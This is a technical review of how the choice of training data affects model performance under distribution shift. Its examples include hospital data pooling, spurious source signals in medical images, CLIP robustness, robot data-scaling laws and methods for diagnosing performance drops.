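Shen and colleagues then used the score to choose three hospitals at a time. For hospital 199, logistic regression trained on all the local data and nothing else had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. (The paper labels both figures "worst three", but also states that the most similar three did best.) Adding a sample from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. The most similar three also did best for hospital 443, although the least similar three slightly improved the LSTM there.

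The results for single hospitals cast some doubt on this success. Of the 11 hospitals whose data could be added to hospital 199's, hospital 443 helped most and hospital 167 did the most harm. But the score had ranked 443 among the three least similar to hospital 199 and 167 among the three most similar. Either the hospitals' data has different effects when combined, or differences of this size are too noisy to rank the hospitals.

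A higher overall AUC did not mean better results for every group of patients. At hospital 443, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-off racial group from 58% to 83%. At hospital 199, doing the same lowered it from 75% to 50%, even though the AUC rose. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples are the reason. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), a later paper on the same 12 hospitals, lists only 42 Black patients among hospital 199's 2,529 stays. A test set of 400 would contain about seven of them, so two or three patients could account for a change that large.

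Tan and colleagues looked for a better way to choose data for a particular group. They started with 1,000 stays at one hospital and added as many as 1,000 from another. The group's share of the added data, the number of its members in that data, and the similarity score computed within the group all failed to predict whether the model's accuracy for the group would improve. But with only 11 other hospitals to compare in each case, a correlation as weak as 0.3 would usually go undetected.

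The effect depended on which hospital's data was added. On average, the best addition raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, the median addition raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. The best and worst additions were identified from results on the test data, so chance exaggerates the gap between them.

What did track the changes was the gap between the share of patients the model expected to die and the share who did die. The gap puts a ceiling on accuracy:

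|average prediction − average outcome| ≤ 1 − accuracy

Adding data that narrowed the gap between predicted and actual deaths for a group tended to raise the model's accuracy for that group. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that errs mainly by missing deaths has an error rate almost equal to the gap. If ten of 100 patients die and the model predicts two deaths, it must be wrong about at least eight patients, so its accuracy is at most 92%. The rule also requires the developer to obtain each hospital's data and train a model on them first, which the similarity score was meant to avoid.

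The value of outside data depends on how much local data a developer has. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) studied 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases. With very few local patients, a model trained only on outside data did best. With more, adjusting the outside model to the local patients worked best, and with many, training on local data alone did. The numbers of local patients at which the best approach changed varied widely. For a children's hospital in China, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients could predict creatinine, a measure of kidney function, as well as one trained on about 300,000 patients from six other databases, nearly all of which exclude children.

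### When the source becomes a clue

Extra data can also make a model worse when they make the training set more like the deployment conditions. In an invented example, a lung disease's only visible sign is a shadow on the X-ray, which appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. Hospitals A and B each supply data on 1,000 patients. The disease affects 40% of A's patients and 5% of B's.

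| | Sick, shadow | Sick, no shadow | Healthy, shadow | Healthy, no shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 320 | 80 | 120 | 480 |
| Hospital B | 40 | 10 | 190 | 760 |

At hospital A, most patients with a shadow are sick, so a model trained there will flag every patient with a shadow as sick. At each of the two hospitals, this model correctly classifies 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy patients, so its worst-group accuracy is 80%.

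Now the developer trains on data from both hospitals. In the pooled data, 360 of the 670 patients with a shadow are sick, so a model that could not tell the hospitals apart would still flag every patient with a shadow and make 400 errors in 2,000 cases. But suppose B's scanner leaves a faint pattern on each image. Only 40 of B's 230 patients with a shadow are sick, so a model that can detect the pattern does better by never flagging anyone from B, which reduces its errors there from 200 to 50. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%, but accuracy on B's sick patients falls from 80% to zero.

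Whether this model is worse depends on what people want from it. As long as 5% of B's patients have the disease, it makes fewer mistakes. But it is useless to the sick patients at B, and if B became a referral centre where 40% had the disease, its accuracy there would drop from 95% to 60%, while flagging every shadow would still be right 80% of the time. The link between scanner and disease is a spurious correlation that appeared only when the developer pooled the two hospitals' data.

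In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in four public collections of chest X-rays, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images. Three collections came from the United States and one from Spain. They trained networks to recognise nine labels: seven diseases, "any disease" and "no finding". Disease rates differed greatly between collections. Fluid in the lungs (edema), for example, appeared in 26% of images in one and 1% in another.

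Compton and colleagues treated each collection of images as one hospital. For each label, they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's. They tested both networks on both hospitals and recorded the lowest accuracy among four groups: the sick and the healthy at each hospital. With four starting hospitals, three possible additions to each, and nine labels, there were 108 settings. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of them (43%), even though it made the training data more like the test data. When they cut the pooled set to the size of the original, the share rose to 51%, which suggests that the larger amount of data had accounted for some of the gains from adding a hospital.

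The networks could easily have recognised the hospital. A network given only an 8 × 8 pixel patch from the centre of an X-ray identified which of the four collections it came from 73% of the time, against 25% by chance. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, repeated the exercise on the same four collections, but blacked out everything except the lungs, heart and nearby vessels so that labels and markers at the edge of the image could not reveal the source. Their best network still scored about 99% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. Given only the outlines of the organs and bones, it scored 89%. Cropping the images or covering their markings is therefore unlikely to stop a network from identifying the source.

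A model can contain such a clue without using it, so Compton and colleagues checked which patients the model became less accurate for. A network that relies on the hospital should become more accurate for sick patients at the hospital with more disease and for healthy patients at the other, and less accurate for everyone else. This happened in 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy fell.

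The shortcut may not explain all of the harm. It can arise whichever hospital has more disease, but for most diseases the harm was greatest when the added hospital had less disease than the first. Adding mostly healthy patients also makes the disease rarer in the training set, and a network trained on it will tend to flag fewer people at both hospitals, even if it cannot tell the hospitals apart. In the invented case, if the disease rate at A had been 30%, fewer than half (46%) of the pooled patients with a shadow would have been sick, and a model that could not distinguish the scanners would have flagged nobody.

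The effect also depended on the disease. Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped networks detect an enlarged heart but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, although the rates of both conditions varied widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so a network needs other clues less. The pneumonia networks did badly in any case, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16%.

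### Balancing the disease rates

One remedy is to make the disease equally common in both hospitals' training data, so that the hospital no longer predicts whether a patient is sick. In the invented case, the developer would discard 875 of B's 950 healthy patients, almost half of the pooled data, leaving 50 sick and 75 healthy. Of B's patients with a shadow, 40 would then be sick and 15 healthy. Treating B differently would no longer improve the model's accuracy, and worst-group accuracy would return to 80%.

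Compton and colleagues balanced their X-rays in this way. In the 47 settings where adding a second hospital's data had made the model worse, the balanced data beat the plain mixture 45 times but beat the single hospital's data only 33 times. In the other 61 settings, balancing did worse than the plain mixture 26 times, probably because it discards images. Across all 108 settings, the share in which two hospitals did worse than one fell from 43% to about 20%.

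Balancing helped most when the two hospitals' disease rates were furthest apart. It also did better when the amount of data stayed the same, lowering worst-group accuracy relative to the plain mixture in 16% of settings instead of 27%. A developer who can still choose which images to collect or label could therefore aim for equal disease rates without discarding any data. These results do not establish why the plain mixtures failed, because discarding healthy patients both removes the link between hospital and disease and makes the disease more common overall.

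Equal disease rates across hospitals do not guarantee that a network will ignore the hospital. Compton and colleagues cite a theoretical result that balancing can fail when the image reveals the hospital only imperfectly. For example, haze on an X-ray might come from disease or from an old scanner. Even if disease and scanner age are unrelated in the training data, evidence of an old scanner makes disease a less likely explanation for the haze, so the network's prediction still depends on what it can infer about the scanner.

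### Outside cancer cases in breast screening

Suspicious findings are rare in breast screening, so one way to get more examples is to add images from collections made up of them. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) did this with 5,997 exams from a Canadian screening programme. They added mammograms from two public collections, one Chinese and one of scanned film. The imbalance between sources was as large as possible, because every added image was abnormal. On the Canadian exams, the AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with the Chinese images, to 0.640 with the scanned film, and to 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, the share of suspicious images that the model detected dropped from 66% to between 53% and 55%, with little or no reduction in false alarms.

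Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues attribute the fall to the source of the images. Every outside image was abnormal, so a model could use the source to predict the label, and the same network could distinguish the three collections almost perfectly. This explanation does not fit well with the models' AUC of only about 0.65 on test sets that included abnormal images from the outside collections, which a model relying on the source should have classified easily. The training design may explain part of the fall instead. Each batch of 80 images contained exactly 20 abnormal ones, so every outside case replaced a Canadian one, and the model was trained on fewer examples of the subtle findings it would be tested on.

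Discarding images to balance the data could not have helped here. This method requires both healthy and sick patients from each source, and neither outside collection contains any normal screening exams.

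## Does variety in the training data prepare a model for conditions nobody sampled?

A developer who knows that a detector will work at night can collect night images, but nobody can deliberately collect data for conditions they haven't thought of. Developers can instead make the training data as varied as possible, in the hope that the model will also work in conditions the data don't cover. Most of the evidence is about models that name the main object in a picture, because researchers have test sets that show the same kinds of object in several styles and settings.

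### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

A model can do better under changed conditions simply because it is a better model in general. To separate the two, Taori, Dave and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), proposed measuring effective robustness. They tested 204 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and on other test sets that share its categories but come from different conditions. Among the 78 models trained in the usual way on ImageNet alone, ordinary accuracy closely predicted accuracy under shift. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that prediction:

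ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy under shift. The function β predicts a standard model's accuracy under shift from its accuracy on the ordinary test.

Taori and colleagues compare a model that scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% under shift with one that scores 90% and 76%. If standard models that score 80% on the ordinary test usually score 68% under the shift, and those that score 90% usually score 79%, the first model has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points and the second has 76 − 79 = −3 points. A developer choosing between them for the shifted conditions would still take the second, which is slightly more accurate there. Effective robustness is more useful for finding out what makes models robust than for choosing a finished one.

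Of the 204 models, 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as training on altered images. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but the gains were small and unreliable. A model trained on 11,000 categories instead of 1,000 gained 2.1 points. Two models trained on the same 300 million images from Google had effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.23 points.

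### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, did much better. It learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text, and was trained to match each image to its own text rather than to the texts of other images. To classify a picture, a user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a duck", and CLIP finds the best match. Most models score about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2, a later repeat of the ImageNet test set with new photographs, than on the original, but CLIP's score fell by only 6 points.

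CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of training data, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the loss function.

They ruled out the amount of data as the explanation by citing earlier work, without running a new experiment. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy, but its accuracy under shift falls about as much as the usual trend predicts, so its effective robustness stays the same.

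To test whether captions improve robustness, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary category labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. When the researchers trained with text again, this time starting from the part of CLIP that processes text, which had already learned from 400 million captions, accuracy rose but effective robustness did not.

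The prompts and the loss function also made little difference. Across more than a hundred prompt variations, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell substantially. Replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses also raises effective robustness while lowering accuracy. Models trained on ImageNet with similar loss functions had little or no effective robustness.

The remaining factor was the images. Fang and colleagues trained a network on only the images from YFCC-15M, a set of almost 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They then trained it further on the 1.7 million images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category, using that name as the label. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness,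 and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

The argument works mostly by ruling out other explanations. This suggests that the training distribution matters but doesn't show which of its properties is responsible, and YFCC differs from ImageNet in more ways than variety.

Later experiments disagree about whether training on captions makes models more robust. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, used a smaller task with 100 categories. An ordinary classifier trained on 2.4 million labelled images was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on 400 million, and with larger training sets the ordinary classifiers were more robust than caption-trained models given the same data. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, instead found CLIP models consistently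 more robust than ordinary classifiers. But both kinds of model became more robust as the training images became more varied in style, which supports Fang and colleagues' main conclusion.

### No source was best for every shift

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models separately on images from six web sources, with 5 to 15 million images from each. The best source depended on the test. Images from the picture agency Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches. RedCaps, a collection from the discussion site Reddit, gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. On ImageNetV2, models trained on all six sources followed the same trend. Carefully curated images from Wikipedia were not necessarily better than images that had gone through very little filtering.

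Nguyen and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, a public collection of captioned images from across the web. On each shift, the models' effective robustness fell between that of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone, and it moved smoothly from one to the other as the proportions changed. Using all 30 million images did not raise effective robustness above that of the better source, although a larger training set can still raise accuracy.

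A developer who knows which shift to expect would therefore get higher effective robustness from the best single source for that shift than from a mixture. Without that knowledge, a mixture at least avoids the worst choice. Nguyen and colleagues also found that averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave nearly the same effective robustness as training one model on both. Developers can use this average to predict a mixture's effective robustness without training a model on it.

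Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 CLIP models with 127 models trained without captions. They used ordinary photographs in which one factor, such as the object's pose or the background, was unusual. The CLIP models were more robust on six of the ten factors, but less robust to unusual poses and to objects only partly in view. Again, no data source was best on every factor. Models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes, while models trained on OpenAI's own collection were more robust to unusual backgrounds and poses. LAION subsets of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images all followed the same trend, which agrees with the earlier evidence that more data of the same kind improves accuracy but not effective robustness.

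### Near-copies of the test images

CLIP may do well on sketches simply because it trained on them, just as a detector trained on night images does well at night. Sketches are unfamiliar to a model trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, but they are common on the web, where CLIP's training data comes from.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first checked whether the training data contained copies of test images. They found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, had a near-duplicate in LAION, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training data. A CLIP model trained on LAION was 69% accurate on sketches with a duplicate in its training data and 35% accurate on those with nothing similar.

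To remove this advantage, they found the ImageNet image most similar to each test sketch, deleted every LAION image that was closer to the sketch, and retrained the model. They deleted 8.3 million of about 200 million images, but accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A standard ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary images would score about 14%. The deleted images therefore accounted for only a small part of CLIP's effective robustness, which fell from about 36 points to 31.

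However, the deletion left many other sketches in the data. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the deletion removed close matches but could leave sketches of cats and chairs. The model could still learn from these what sketches look like.

### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, closed that gap by removing all drawn and painted images. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, "renditions" (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and used part of this set to train a classifier to sort the rest. At least 6.4% (about 11 million) of the images left after the 2023 deletions were renditions.

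They extracted 57 million images from LAION that were almost certainly natural and trained a CLIP model on those alone. It was 17.8% accurate on renditions, while a model trained on an equally large random sample of LAION, which included renditions, was 39.6% accurate. On natural images, the first model was slightly better, at 39.7% against 37.0%. Replacing 13 million of its natural training images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions to 40.8% and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point.

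Adding more natural images did not make up for the lack of renditions. Whether the training set had 4 million images or 57 million, the model trained without renditions was only about 40% as accurate as the one trained with them on most rendition tests. However, a model trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

The 17.8% is well above chance, so something learned from photographs carries over to drawings. The figure may slightly overstate how much, because the sorting was about 98% precise and roughly a million of the 57 million images may not have been clearly natural.

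This experiment removed sketches and every related style together, so it cannot show whether paintings and clip art would have prepared the model for sketches. Kempf and colleagues tested that directly by training CLIP models on similarly sized collections of mostly natural images and varying which other styles they added. They tested every model on sketches of the same set of objects.

| Images used in training | Accuracy on the test sketches |
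|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5% |
| Natural images and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of some other objects among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same four styles, plus sketches of objects not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| The same four styles, plus sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3% |

More varied training data, with no sketches in it, raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points over training on natural images only. This gain cannot come from having seen sketches in training. Training on sketches of the tested objects raised accuracy by another 14 points, so variety alone provided about 43% of the total gain.

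Surprisingly, the third row of the table shows that adding sketches to the training data made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut. If the training sketches show only certain objects, the model can treat the sketch style as evidence for those objects and against all others. The same problem arose with the hospital scanner, which indicated how common a disease was. When the added sketches showed only objects that were not possible answers in the test, the shortcut could not hurt test accuracy, which rose to 36.9%. A developer who collects night images of cars but not of cyclists might have the same problem.

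Variety also failed to help with one style, very simple line doodles. A model trained on all the styles, including doodles of some objects, recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those objects but 1.7% of doodles of objects it had seen only in other styles. Kempf and colleagues examined the network's internal workings and found that it processed doodles differently from the other styles, with fewer shared components. Learning to recognise dogs in photographs and paintings therefore did little to help it recognise a doodle of a dog. Variety seems to help when a new condition is similar enough to the sampled ones for the model to process them in the same way, which is difficult to judge for a condition nobody has seen.

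### How many places a robot needs

For a robot, varied data usually means data from many places. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues measured how many places are enough. In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task and a network learns to reproduce their movements from camera images. The demonstrators used a hand-held gripper that was easy to carry from place to place.

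Most of the data came from two tasks. In one, the robot poured water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it placed a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. For each task, people recorded 120 demonstrations for each of 32 objects in the same environment, for each of 32 environments with the same object, and for each of 32 pairs that combined a different object with a different environment. Lin and colleagues trained networks on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these objects, environments or pairs, and varied the fraction of the demonstrations they used.

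Every test used new objects, new environments, or both. In the test of both, the robot made five attempts in each of eight new environments, with two new objects per environment. A tester gave points for every step, and these were converted to a score between 0 and 1. To limit bias, the network for each attempt was picked at random from several, and all the networks started from the same arrangement of objects.

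The shortfall from a perfect score followed an approximate power law:

1 − S = β · X^α

S is the score, X is the number of training objects, environments or environment-object pairs, and β and α are constants fitted to the results, with α negative. For the mouse task, the fitted law predicts that a score of 0.99 in new environments with new objects would take 1,191 pairs. The robot scored 0.933 on this task in tests of the recommended approach, which uses 32 pairs. These two figures imply an α of roughly −0.5, so quadrupling the number of pairs about halves the shortfall from a perfect score of 1.

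The forecast of 1,191 pairs is uncertain because each fit uses only six points. That is too few to estimate how much error would remain however much data was collected, which the constant in Rolf and colleagues' formula represents. If some error would remain, the robot would need more than 1,191 pairs to reach 0.99, or might never reach it.

More demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. The score levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. Adding environments continued to help even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. The robot handled new objects more easily than new environments, scoring above 0.8 on unfamiliar objects after training on only eight. Using several objects in each environment helped when there were few environments, but made almost no difference once there were 16.

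Lin and colleagues therefore recommend about 32 environments, each with its own object and 50 demonstrations. They tested this on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. In new environments with new objects, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at folding and 90% at unplugging. Success rates varied between environments, with a standard deviation of 14 to 17 percentage points, so the robot did considerably worse in some places than the average suggests.

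The results also relied on varied data beyond the 32 pairs. The part of the network that processes camera images came from DINOv2, a model trained on a large general collection of images. In the water-pouring task, the network scored 0.90 with this pretraining and 0.03 when it learned to process images from the demonstrations alone. A team without a suitable pretrained model could not expect 32 environments to be enough.

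The test environments were new places of the same kind, a milder change than a new kind of place. A robot trained in 32 rooms can work in another room and still fail outdoors in the rain. The robot results resemble the CLIP results in this respect. Sampling many examples of a condition prepares a model better for new examples of that condition than for a condition missing from the training data.

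### Rare events on the road

Even data from many places may contain few examples of a rare event. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, offers driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas. On November 11, 2026, California restricted Waymo's cars from driving on freeways, and the company then paused its freeway rides in every market. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles.

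Waymo had faced the same problem earlier in the year. In June, it recalled more than 3,800 cars after cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Some had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Dent's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (2026) attributes those earlier incidents to "a software issue".

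A software issue could lie in how the cars detect signs, their maps, their route planning or a trained model. These reports do not show that the training data lacked closures, or that more recordings would have prevented the November incidents. By then, the company had at least 13 earlier cases to study, so closures were not a condition that nobody had sampled.

Closures do illustrate why collecting data at random is a slow way to cover rare events. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain kind of closure affects one trip in 10,000. If a developer records 10,000 random trips, the chance that none of them includes such a closure is

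(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

A service that makes 100,000 trips a week would meet about ten of these closures every week. To be 99% sure of recording at least one beforehand, the developer would need about 46,000 trips, and a single recording is very little to train on. A developer who suspects closures are a problem can instead send cars to roadworks and collect hundreds of examples in far fewer trips.

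## How can one find out which data to collect?

When a model does badly in a new place, its developers can label examples from that place, record an extra variable for the examples they already have, or give some of those existing examples more weight, which takes almost no extra work. They usually don't have the resources to do all three. Which of these helps depends on why performance fell.

### Splitting a drop in performance into its causes

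*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a method that attributes part of a drop in performance to changed inputs and the rest to a changed relation between input and answer. The method needs labelled target data, but only enough to test a model, which is far less than it takes to train one.

The difficulty is that a developer can compare the relation in two places only for inputs that occur in both. Records of people under 25 reveal nothing about how age 50 affects employment. Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a shared distribution of inputs:

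s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

As before, p and q are the source and target distributions, and ∝ means that the values are scaled to add up to 1. An input has a high share if it is common in both distributions and a share of zero if it is missing from either.

Let R_P(x) be the model's average error on input x when the answers follow the source relation, and R_Q(x) its average error when they follow the target relation. Write E_P, E_S and E_Q for averages over the source, shared and target inputs. The rise in error is then

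E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first part is large if the inputs that appear in both the source data and deployment are harder than the usual source inputs. The middle part holds the inputs fixed and changes only the relation. The last part is large if the model does badly on inputs that are common in deployment but rare or absent in the source data.

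Detector A, the invented pedestrian detector, can be treated as having the time of day as its only input. It misses 8.5% of pedestrians in its test set, where 10% appear at night, and 22.5% in the service, where half do. In the shared distribution, about 21% appear at night and the detector misses 12.2%. Of the 14-point rise, 3.7 points come from harder shared inputs, 10.3 from inputs that are rarer in the source data, and none from a changed relation. The larger share of pedestrians at night accounts for the whole rise. Cai and colleagues accept that the boundary between the two input parts is somewhat arbitrary and suggest treating them as similar in practice.

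Real inputs have too many variables for anyone to count how often each input occurs. Cai and colleagues therefore train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, much as the hospital similarity score does. A source example gets a large weight if, according to the classifier, it could well have come from the target data, and almost none if it could only have come from the source. Target examples are weighted the same way, with the roles reversed.

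### What each cause calls for

Cai and colleagues tried the method on models that use US census records to predict whether a person has a job. They built three shifts with known causes. The table gives each part of the drop in percentage points.

| Source data | Harder shared inputs | Changed relation | Rare or absent inputs | Remedy | Accuracy on target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61% → 70% |
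| Only people aged 25 or under | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| All ages, but too many aged 25 or under | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

In the first case, the target was Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Education affects employment, so two people with the same records have different chances of a job in the two states. Adding education to the West Virginia records fixed most of the problem without any training data from Maryland. The decomposition shows that the relation changed but not which variable is missing, so a developer has to guess from knowledge of the subject. If no variable explains the change, the remaining option is to label enough target data to train on.

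In the second case, the target was the general population. Reweighting could not have helped, because the source data included no older people. The classifier that separated source from target relied mostly on age, so the researchers could see that they needed to survey older people. The zero for a changed relation applies only to people aged 25 or under. Any change among older people would count under rare or absent inputs, since there are no source data to compare them with.

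In the third case, reweighting raised accuracy by 11 points, even though rare or absent inputs again account for most of the drop, which would seem to call for new data. Reweighting worked because the source data contained some older people, but too few. A developer therefore needs to check whether the inputs are rare or missing altogether, since the size of their contribution to the drop doesn't show which. The case studies also compare each remedy only with the original model, not with the other remedies, so they don't show that the indicated remedy was the best choice.

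Whether a shift counts as changed inputs or a changed relation depends on what the input includes. If education is recorded, Maryland simply has more people of a kind that West Virginia also has, but if it isn't, the same difference shows up as a changed relation. Cai and colleagues found something similar with satellite images, which they compared by their representation inside a network. An ordinary network lost 7.4 points of accuracy on later images, all of it from changed inputs. A second network, trained to represent old and new images alike, still lost 7.0 points, but 5.3 of them came from a changed relation, so the training had mostly moved the loss from changed inputs to a changed relation.

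The method works with average error, so it cannot explain a fall in worst-group accuracy. It also fails if the two places have no inputs in common.

The relation between inputs and labels may change for only part of a population, and new labels are most useful there. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to look for such regions in tabular data. The method fits one model to the source data and another to the target data, compares their predictions on inputs common to both, and fits a small decision tree to the size of the disagreement. Each branch of the tree is a short rule, such as an age range combined with an occupation, that a survey team can use to choose whom to survey. The models can also disagree because one of them had few examples to learn from, so these regions need checking on fresh data.

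### Which groups need their own data

Rolf and colleagues found that the value of a group's own examples varies greatly between tasks, but they had to train many models to find out. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict this value from a single trained model.

They hypothesize that which data to collect depends on the numbers a network computes just before it gives its answer. If these numbers are similar for two groups whenever the correct answer is the same, a rule learned on one group should work on the other, and changing the groups' shares of the training data should make little difference. If the numbers differ, each group needs its own examples.

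To measure the separation, they take one of these numbers, sort its values into 50 bins for each group, and calculate

TV = ½ · Σ |a_b − c_b|

where a_b and c_b are the shares of the two groups that fall in bin b. This quantity, the total variation distance, is 0 if the groups look identical and 1 if they never overlap. They average it over all the numbers in the layer, comparing only examples with the same correct answer.

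They also prove a limit on how much the groups' shares can matter. Suppose two models use the same internal representation and differ only in the group shares of the data that trained their last layer. If the separation is at most ε, then for each group

|difference in group accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |difference in overall accuracy|

Rebalancing cannot do much when separation between the groups is low, and it may not help even when separation is high. The proof uses the distance between the groups' full representations, but the experiments use an average over single numbers, which can be smaller. A low measured value is therefore good evidence that rebalancing will do little, but it does not guarantee this.

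The first test used handwritten digits in red or green, which a network had to sort into odd and even. Its representation barely separated the colours, but it separated digits below five from the rest about twice as much. As predicted, the network did equally well on a colour left out of the final stage of training, but much worse on a group of digits left out of that stage.

Alloula and colleagues then studied chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. For each way of dividing a dataset into two groups, they trained models on 11 sets of equal size, with one group's share rising from 0 to 100%. When they retrained the whole network on the X-rays, this increase improved accuracy on that group by about 3.4 points for frontal and side views, 2.6 points for portable and fixed scanners, and 0.4 points for men and women. For skin photographs grouped by source collection, the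 gain was 12.9 points.

Separation predicted these differences much better in some cases than in others. With full retraining or training from scratch, its correlation with sensitivity to the groups' shares ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, so it accounted for between a tenth and nearly nine-tenths of the variation. For two large X-ray models that others had trained on more than a million images, the correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. Each correlation rests on few points, because the researchers divided the skin data in only five ways and the comments in six.

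Other explanations did worse overall. The model's existing performance on a group, for instance, barely correlated with sensitivity in the skin data (0.06) and correlated moderately in the X-rays (0.52). But in the comments that correlation was 0.93, and the imbalance between toxic and harmless comments had a correlation of −0.95 with sensitivity. On that dataset, these simpler measures would have been about as useful to a developer as separation.

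For the large X-ray models, balancing the data by type of view and scanning procedure raised average accuracy for the imaging groups by two to three points, while balancing by sex or ethnic group had little effect. This suggests balancing by view and procedure first. A developer with only a small sample of a new group should be careful, because small samples exaggerate the distance between groups. In the skin data, where the smallest group had 60 images, even groups drawn at random had a separation above 0.25. Comparing the result with a random split of the same size would show how much of it is noise.

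These experiments changed the make-up of the training set but kept its size fixed, so they don't show what happens when a developer adds data. Alloula and colleagues also warn against using their results to set exact proportions.

### Valuing each example by its effect in use

Separation describes whole groups. An influence function estimates the effect of a single training example on any chosen measure of performance, without retraining the model. For an example z, a measure f and a model with parameters θ,

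influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The last factor describes how the error on z changes as the parameters move. H is the curvature of the training error, and multiplying by its inverse makes the move larger in directions that the existing data constrain only weakly. The first factor converts the move into a change in performance. Dividing by the number of training examples gives the estimated effect of adding one copy of z to the training data.

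In a toy example of the approximation, the model is a single number, the average of ten training values, which is 4. The value in deployment is 6, so the squared error is 4. A new training value of 9 is 5 above the average, so adding it should move the average by about 5/10 = 0.5. When the average is 4, the squared error falls at a rate of 4 per unit of movement, so the estimated new error is 4 − 4 × 0.5 = 2. Recomputing the average gives 4.45 and a squared error of 2.39, so the estimated change has the right direction and roughly the right size.

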